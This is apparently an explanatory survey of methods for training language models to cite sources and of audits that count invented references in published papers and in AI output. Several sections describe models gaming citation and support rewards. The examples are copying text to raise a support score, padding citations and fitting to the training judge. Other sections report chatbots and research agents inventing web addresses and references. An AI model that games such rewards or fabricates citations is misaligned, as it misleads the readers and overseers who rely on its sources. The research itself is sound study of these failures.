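*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model trained to back each answer with a quotation from a web page. The software forced every quotation to match the page word for word. People compared pairs of answers and marked whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quotation. A smaller model learned from about 33,000 such pairs to predict which answer people would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward for training GopherCite.

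On questions that called for an explanation, raters found 36 percent of answers plausible and supported after ordinary training on good examples, and 46 percent after reinforcement learning. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised this to 67 percent, so the reward helped more for choosing among answers than for training the model.

The reward model received only the quotation, not the surrounding page, so it could not detect a missing qualification. Menick and colleagues acknowledge the risk of cherry-picked quotations. A supported answer can also be false. Raters accepted the claim that Red Bull gives you wings because the quoted page repeated the slogan.

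### Removing the cited passage

Human ratings are expensive. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, replaced them with a reward that the model computes from its own probabilities. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence given the text before it. SelfCite measures how much less likely a sentence becomes when the program removes the cited passages, and how likely it stays when the program keeps only those passages. If *r* is the sentence, *C* all the supplied text and *E* the cited passages, the two scores are

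$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is their sum, in which the probability given the full text cancels out:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

In this example, the model assigns a log-probability of −10 to the sentence "On one river, a neural network reduced the error of day-ahead forecasts by a fifth" when given the full context. This value and the others in the table are invented.

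| Passages cited | Without the cited passages | With only the cited passages | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor and Lind | −16 | −11 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Marsh | −11 | −15 | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| Both | −24 | −10 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

A reward of 5 means the sentence is about 150 times as likely ($e^5$) when the model is given only Okafor and Lind as when it is given everything else. Marsh gets a negative reward because the model doesn't need that passage. Citing both gets by far the highest reward, because removing both leaves the model with no source for the result. The reward can therefore favour an extra citation that a careful author would leave out.

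Chuang and colleagues first used the reward without training the model. For each sentence, the model proposed ten citations and the program kept the one with the highest reward, excluding most that covered more than 384 tokens. They then trained the model on answers to about 2,000 questions, with the selected citations labelled as preferred and the original ones as rejected.

The test used LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, with GPT-4o as the judge. The starting model, already trained to cite, averaged 73.8 for recall and precision combined. Choosing among ten candidates raised the score to 77.5, further training alone raised it to 77.9, and both together raised it to 79.1. Further training therefore helped about as much as choosing among ten candidates, without the need to generate them.

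The tendency towards extra citations showed up in training. The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, so Chuang and colleagues added random nearby citations to the rejected versions to equalize the lengths. Without this step, the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and precision on one of the five test sets fell from 78 to 63 percent. The combined score on that test set fell below the starting model's.

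A more basic limit of SelfCite for surveys is that the preferred and rejected versions contain the same sentences, so the training teaches the model where to cite but not to write narrower claims. The reward also measures how much the model relied on a source to produce a sentence, not whether the source supports it. Removing Okafor and Lind's paper might make "Neural networks forecast floods more accurately than hydrological models" much less likely, and citing them for it would then earn a high reward. SelfCite should help most with citations of the wrong paper and least with overreach, which was the more common fault in AutoSurvey.

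*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model to credit a passage only when the passage influenced its answer. On multiple-choice questions, the untrained model credited 65 percent of the passages that had not influenced its answer, while the trained versions credited 21 to 38 percent. The trained versions also credited fewer of the passages that had influenced their answers, 86 to 92 percent compared with 98 percent for the untrained model.

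### Rewarding citations in long reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter deep research agent. They first trained it on about 16,000 example searches and answers, then had it write reports on about 9,000 questions. A judge model scored each report against a list of criteria for that question. Another model kept adding criteria during training, based on what the agent had found and where its reports differed.

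A separate reward covered citations. For each claim, the judge rated support *s* as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0, and relevance *q* as 1 or 0. An uncited claim got *q* = 1, with *s* = 1 if it needed no citation and *s* = 0 if it did. The score for a claim and the reward for the report were

$$f = \frac{2sq}{s+q}, \qquad \text{reward} = 0.6\,\bar{f} + 0.4\,v$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average over all claims and *v* is the share of cited identifiers that belong to a passage the agent retrieved. If *s* and *q* are both 0, so is *f*.

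This reward avoids one flaw in AutoSurvey's formulas. An unsupported claim scores 0 with or without its citation, so deleting the citation gains nothing. Two other flaws remain:

- **Overreach is cheap.** A partially supported claim scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the judge finds the sweeping flood claim partially supported, it gets two-thirds of the credit of an accurate one.
- **Extra citations can be free.** The judge rates the relevance of all the passages cited for a claim together, so adding Marsh to a correct citation of Okafor and Lind probably costs nothing.

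After reinforcement learning, citation precision on 100 questions about scientific literature rose from 65 to 91 percent, and recall rose from 52 to 72 percent. A GPT model had supplied the rewards, but a Gemini model judged this test, so the gain is unlikely to come only from fitting the text to one judge.

The citation reward may not have caused most of this gain. Shao, Asai and colleagues split a training run after 650 steps and continued one copy with the reward and one without. The copy without it scored 86.7 on the literature questions, and the copy with it scored 86.4. Citation precision and recall make up half of this score. The main run also dropped the reward after 650 steps. But both copies had the reward before the split, so the experiment shows only that keeping it longer did not improve the score.

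A larger model can do as well without such training. On the same questions, Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed program built around Claude Sonnet, had 92 percent precision and 81 percent recall. It cost $1.30 per question, compared with about $0.002 for DR Tulu. Training has the clearest advantage when someone needs many reports from a small, cheap model.

The training takes a lot of compute, and DR Tulu's final run used 27,000 GPU-hours. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed by collecting the evidence first and deriving both the question and the scoring criteria from it. With 9,000 such examples, its eight-billion-parameter model performed about as well as earlier open models while using roughly a thirteenth of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. The comparison was of whole reports, so it doesn't show whether the citations were equally good.

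Other rewards from 2026 define a good citation differently. In *AgentCPM-Report* (2026), the program compares the model's citations with a reference set and gives a citation score of zero if any citation is invented. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a difficult question into separate facts and rewards a search agent for each fact that a cited page supports and that connects to the final answer. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a published author cited. This could teach a model to choose Okafor and Lind over Marsh, but it relies on the author having cited the right paper.

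Some systems are trained with rewards that have no separate term for whether cited sources support the claims. The reward in *O-Researcher* (2026) combines tool use and formatting with a judge's rating of comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well the report follows instructions. A report could score well on all of these and still misstate its sources.

### Safe sentences

The simplest reward for support is the share of sentences that a checker finds supported by the supplied passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed that a model can raise this share by copying. If the passages support a share $s_c$ of copied sentences and $s_a$ of the sentences the model writes itself, and ρ is the share of sentences it copies, then

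$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Suppose 98 percent of copied sentences and 80 percent of the model's own sentences are supported. Raising the copied share from 40 to 70 percent lifts the reward from 87 to 93 percent, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on this reward. They also tried two common remedies, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table gives results on one set of questions.

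| Training | Supported sentences | Words copied | Answer length | Questions declined | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training with the support reward alone produced nearly perfect scores but much worse answers. The copying penalty stopped the copying, but the model then declined to answer most of the questions.

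Their own method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it instead of copying it, the sentence says more than the question already does, and the passages support it. It also changes which text training reinforces. The usual algorithm gives every sentence in an answer the same push, so a copied sentence benefits from being in a good answer. ASC compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers to that question:

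$$a = \frac{\text{credit} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits in the group, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes a sentence more likely if its credit is above the mean and less likely if it is below, regardless of the rest of the answer.

Across four models and five question sets, ASC reduced the unsupported share of the models' own sentences by a median of 38 percent, and the models wrote more supported sentences of their own. People who checked one model's answers found 25 percent of the sentences unsupported after training, down from 33 percent before. This human check is better evidence than a judge's score because it doesn't depend on a language model.

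ASC still rewards staying close to a source. Its copying test detects matching words, so a close paraphrase of one abstract can get full credit. The sentence "Agencies with long gauge records have the most to gain from neural networks" would get none unless the passages established it, even if it were a sensible conclusion from three experiments. A survey-writing model trained this way might list findings accurately but rarely compare them. ASC also checks each sentence against all the supplied passages together, so it doesn't teach the model which passage to cite.

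### Padding and lenient judges

A reward that counts citations without checking the cited sources encourages a model to add unnecessary citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested this with a preference model trained only on surface features of citations. It preferred the output of post-trained models to that of the base models 86 percent of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. The post-trained models also invented far more references when a prompt asked for citations. The study did not change any model's reward, so it can't show that rewards caused the fabrication. The models may simply have been trying to follow the instruction.

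Limiting the number of citations is a partial remedy, because a model can still pad its text within the limits. *AgentCPM-Report* allows at most 12 citations per paragraph. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, reduces the reward when there are more than 3.5 citations per source.

The judge may also accept claims that people would reject. Training gives the model many thousands of chances to produce such claims, and each time the judge accepts one, similar claims become more likely.

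Shao, Asai and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on benchmarks. They suspect one reason is that the models were fitting to the judge used in training. The problem may be worse for long texts. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models and concluded that they still judge long texts poorly. Their results varied with the length of the text and the position of the error.

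### From answers to survey subsections

GopherCite, SelfCite, DR Tulu and ASC were all tested on questions, so none of the results show how well a trained model would draft a survey subsection from a fixed evidence set. DR Tulu comes closest, because its answers to the literature questions averaged 36 citations. But it ran its own searches, and better searches could account for part of the gain. The DR Tulu paper also describes a model trained on a request for a survey of retrieval methods, but that model had no search tools, and the experiment tested only the scoring criteria.

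Other researchers have trained models to write whole sections without measuring support in this way. *Assembling the CREW* (2026) trains several agents to write related work sections together. The reward for the draft combines relevance with a measure of text density, and neither measures whether a cited paper supports its sentence. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model received a research paper with one section missing, sometimes the related work, and wrote that section. Experts preferred the trained model's version to the original model's 16 times out of 18. But they judged the writing as a whole, and the model worked from the rest of the paper, not from the papers it cited.

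Such training is harder for long documents. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), which trains models to write reports from an outline, points out that earlier methods usually give a single reward after the whole document is finished. For a survey with hundreds of citations, that reward gives little information about which sentences went wrong. Survey programs already draft in subsections, so a developer could reward each subsection separately, or each sentence, as ASC does.

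Such a reward would also need to account for whether the draft cites the important papers. When Chaganti used a program to repair weak claims in finished drafts, the claims became better supported, but the drafts cited fewer of the papers they should have. A model rewarded only for support could learn to make the same trade-off.

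## How common are invented references, and how are they caught?

A program that links every citation to a stored record can keep invented papers out of a survey. Many chatbots and web agents don't do this, and neither does a researcher who pastes a chatbot's references into a manuscript. Researchers have looked for the resulting errors in both model output and published papers.

### Web addresses that never existed

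Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Their program requested each page and, if it didn't load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They counted a dead address as stale if it had a saved copy and as invented if it didn't. The table shows six of the ten systems.

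| System | Addresses | Dead | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 percent of their addresses, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight systems that ran a simpler search. The gap comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents combine patterns from the pages they read into plausible new addresses, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not inspect either product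 to check.

The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone saved it counts as invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, although they acknowledge that this error raises the rates.

They also released a correction tool, urlhealth, which runs the same check and labels each address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. When three models used it while answering 435 questions, the share of dead addresses in their final answers fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

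These final rates exclude addresses labelled unknown, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated requests. Such addresses made up 10 to 20 percent of those the models proposed. When the researchers opened 600 of them in a real browser, 11 percent were dead, which would add about two percentage points to Claude's final rate. The tool also needs a capable model. GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds.

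Models invent more references when they have no search. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 models invented between 14 and 95 percent of their citations. The rate rose from 28 percent for works dated 2000 to 99 percent for works dated 2025.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims. A citation quota may therefore replace unsupported claims with invalid references, though 36 documents is a small sample.

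Evidence on whether the problem is disappearing is mixed. Gubailovsky (2026), writing in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never cited works that don't exist. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on legal drafting, in which GPT-5.1 invented 6.6 percent of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. Both results could be right, since GPT-5.1 dates from 2025 and court cases may be harder to recall than papers.

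### Estimates from published papers

The largest audit is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They tried to match 111 million references, from 2.5 million papers, to real titles. Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors and gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to say which references were invented. They estimated how far the unmatched share had risen above its earlier level. Their regression is more elaborate, but the idea is

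$$\text{excess}_t = N_t\,(u_t - u_0)$$

where $N_t$ is the number of references in month *t*, $u_t$ is the share without a match, and $u_0$ is the share before language models came into wide use. If $u_0$ is 1.0 percent and $u_t$ is 1.4 percent, a month with 100,000 references has an excess of 400.

| Collection | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
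| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted total of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is much less exact than it looks. It is extrapolated to the end of the year from trends up to August, and nearly two-thirds of the monthly figure comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues scaled up the count from a 10 percent sample.

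The unmatched share could also have risen for reasons other than invented references, such as authors citing more obscure sources after 2022. But arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more excess unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which makes language models the likelier cause. The estimate leaves out references that combine a real title with false authors, so it may well be too low.

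Most of the increase came from papers with a few unmatched references among many sound ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The problem was worse among small teams and authors with few earlier publications.

Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet* and found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers from early 2026. According to Retraction Watch, the rate was one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025, so the share of affected papers rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. The reported twelvefold increase probably counts references instead of papers.

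CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that an audit found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000, over a little more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice that number in a single month, although both audits drew on PubMed Central.

The gap most likely exists because Topaz and colleagues could check only some of the references. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they kept only references with a PubMed ID and left out the other 23 percent. An invented paper has no record in PubMed, so many of the fakes were probably among the references they left out. They also used only the open-access part of the collection. Practical Neurology reports that they checked how often their flags were right, but not how many fakes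 they missed. Their figures are therefore better evidence of the trend in fabricated references than of the total number.

Smaller audits have covered particular conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers three leading language-processing conferences over two years. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyzes invented references that the AI-detection company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examines research on computing education.

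| Audit | Papers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | 20 papers with an invented reference in 2024, 275 in 2025 |
| Ansari | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | 100 invented references in 53 papers |
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 from eight AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | 2,530 suspicious references out of 2.2 million |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 on computing education, 2021–April 2026 | 30 invented references in 14 papers |

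In three of these audits, people confirmed that the references were invented, while the *GhostCite* figure counts references that software flagged. At the most recent conferences, about 1 percent of papers were affected at NeurIPS 2025, 2.3 percent at the 2026 computing education symposium and 3.7 percent at EMNLP 2025. The audits used different definitions and databases, so these rates are a poor basis for ranking the conferences.

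### What the audits can't show

None of these audits records how each paper was written, so an invented reference could have come from a chatbot without search, a web agent, a reference manager that imported a bad record, or a person.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, believes that almost all invented references come from researchers who prompt general chatbots without a search tool. He also cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5 percent copied reference records without checking them. Zhao and colleagues, however, found the steepest rise in invented references from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and think the spread of AI search and research agents may explain the delay. Slow adoption of ordinary chatbots could also explain it.

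The audits therefore provide very little evidence about programs that draft from retrieved papers. AutoSurvey could cite the wrong paper in every paragraph and still add nothing to these counts, because each reference would be to a real paper. A rise in invented references on arXiv also does not show that survey-writing programs are getting worse.

### How a check works

Most large checks begin by extracting the reference list and dividing each entry into a title, authors, venue and year. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a standard program for this step, sometimes recovered only about 10 references from a paper with 50, so they used a second program to locate the reference list first.

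The next step compares each title with databases of real papers. Sakai and colleagues count the edit distance *d*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and calculate

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the titles in characters. If no title in the databases reaches 0.9, the program flags the reference.

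One paper in their study cited "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural." The real title continues with "language generation tasks," but Semantic Scholar had cut it short. Because 26 of the 86 characters are missing, the similarity is 0.70 and the program flags a real paper. The program can also make the opposite error. If a model cited Okafor and Lind's invented example paper as *Predicting River Levels a Day Ahead at Eleven Gauges* instead of *Twelve*, the similarity would still be above 0.9, and the reference would pass even if it were to a different paper that doesn't exist.

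References that fail the first comparison usually get a wider search. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1 percent of references on the first attempt. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.3 percent of references unmatched. Extracting the titles again reduced this to 1.5 percent. They then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar, which covers more sources than most databases.

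Naming individual references as invented requires a final check by hand. Sakai and colleagues followed each reference's links and identifiers, then searched the web for its title. They called a reference invented if they found no such paper, or if at least two details, such as the authors and the page numbers, matched no reliable source.

A language model without search is a poor substitute for these steps. In *GhostCite*, models averaged 38 percent accuracy when judging whether citations were valid, which is worse than guessing.

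### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate checker gives mostly false alarms when invented references are rare. Suppose a checker catches every fake but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of real references. On the 97.1 million references in the *Lancet* audit, it would flag about 97,000 real references along with the 4,046 fakes, so only 4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of references that are invented, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of real references that it flags by mistake, then

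$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The answer depends heavily on *p*. Zhao and colleagues estimated *p* at 0.27 percent for PubMed Central, and at that rate the same checker would be right 73 percent of the time.

Real checkers make more mistakes than this imaginary one. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged at least one reference in each of 2,950 papers, but they confirmed an invented reference in only 295. The other 2,655 papers each had at least one false alarm, so the program wrongly flagged at least about 0.36 percent of the 741,656 references it extracted.

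The number of flags in a paper is informative, because parsing errors rarely hit several references in the same list.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

A conference that checked only papers with four or more flags would examine 77 papers instead of 2,950, but it would miss 236 of the 295 affected papers, since most had only one or two flags.

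Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 of 464 candidates. Many references looked wrong because of faulty records. For example, the publisher's database had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar," although the printed reference was correct. The 30 cases are a minimum because about 74,000 references had no match in the publisher's records, and the researchers followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite computing education venues.

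False alarms are a burden mainly for publishers and conferences, which have to screen thousands of papers and may accuse someone unfairly. They are a much smaller burden for someone checking a single survey. In a survey with 200 references, a checker with a false-alarm rate of 0.36 percent would wrongly flag fewer than one reference on average, and looking it up takes a few minutes.

### Records that hide an error

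A reference can also pass a title check and still be wrong. Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real title with authors who had not written the paper. They found these by comparing author lists. A Nature feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026) describes a similar case. The researcher Cabanac found a citation of his own work with a title that resembled that of his 2021 preprint, but with the wrong journal and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint.

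In 33 of the 100 NeurIPS references, Ansari recorded a valid link or number that belonged to a different paper. (Ansari also concludes that every reference combined several kinds of fault, but the method required two labels for each one, so this result was guaranteed.)

An existence check can't detect a misattributed citation or an unsupported claim, or show whether a paper is still considered sound. A retracted paper normally keeps its title and record, so the checker also has to consult a list of retractions, such as Retraction Watch's public database.

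The journal cited may also be a problem. Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, looked for references to journals suspected of charging authors without proper review. Among 2025 arXiv submissions whose reference files cited at least one work, 1.15 percent cited such a journal. Florath had to correct for errors from matching journals by name, which had attached evidence against one journal to an unrelated one in 19.6 percent of the references first labelled predatory.

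An invented paper is hardest to catch once it has entered the databases. Google Scholar creates a record for a work that other papers cite, even if it has never found the work itself. Sakai and colleagues found such a record for a nonexistent paper on attacks against language models, supposedly from ACL 2024, which at least two papers cite. Zhao and colleagues found that these records have multiplied since 2024. Their check accepts a title if several papers cite it consistently, so it would accept an invented reference if enough papers repeated it.

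Some of these records are older than chatbots. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one nonexistent work to citations in papers dated 2019 and 2021. An author may therefore copy an invented reference from a respected index without using AI. Ansari found that an invented reference in a NeurIPS paper had already appeared in an early version of another paper. A model may have learned it from there.

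### What the venues have done

arXiv introduced a rule aimed directly at surveys. According to its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer science section now considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. The Decoder reports that authors must show proof of acceptance, and that the reason was a flood of such papers, many of them generated with AI. The rule doesn't cover ordinary research papers. 404 Media had to correct an article that suggested otherwise.

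The rule should reduce the number of surveys that arXiv's volunteers have to read, but peer review is a weak filter for invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85 percent of those references remained in the published versions. The sample includes only preprints that were published, so it doesn't show how many bad papers the journals rejected. The NeurIPS papers had also passed three to five reviewers each. arXiv's moderators do somewhat better than chance. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in the papers they rejected as in those they accepted, but an estimated 79 percent of all invented references still got through moderation.

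In May 2026, arXiv added a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) lists invented references and leftover remarks from the model as examples. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

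By October, arXiv had also limited how much anyone can submit. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up. Gooding (2026) puts the limit at two submissions a month and notes disagreement over applying it to everyone, including authors with no record of poor work.

Denny and colleagues summarize other publishers' penalties. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) may retract a paper over integrity problems caused by AI. Its journal on computing education lists fabricated references among the grounds for rejecting a paper without review. Another journal does not let authors resubmit a paper if it has found fabricated references in it.

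Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an invented reference can come from a database that looks reliable. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission and ask for corrections when only a few references are wrong. Ansari wants conferences to make automated checks mandatory at submission. These proposals are compatible, and the false-alarm figures are a reason to ask authors about flagged references before penalising them. But an author who cites a paper that doesn't exist can't have read it, wherever the reference came from, so some penalty for repeated or extensive cases seems fair.

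The penalties are unlikely to apply to the most common errors in a survey drafted from retrieved papers. arXiv's policy also covers other mistakes in AI-generated text, but a moderator can show that a paper does not exist much more easily than that a sentence overstates what a real paper says.
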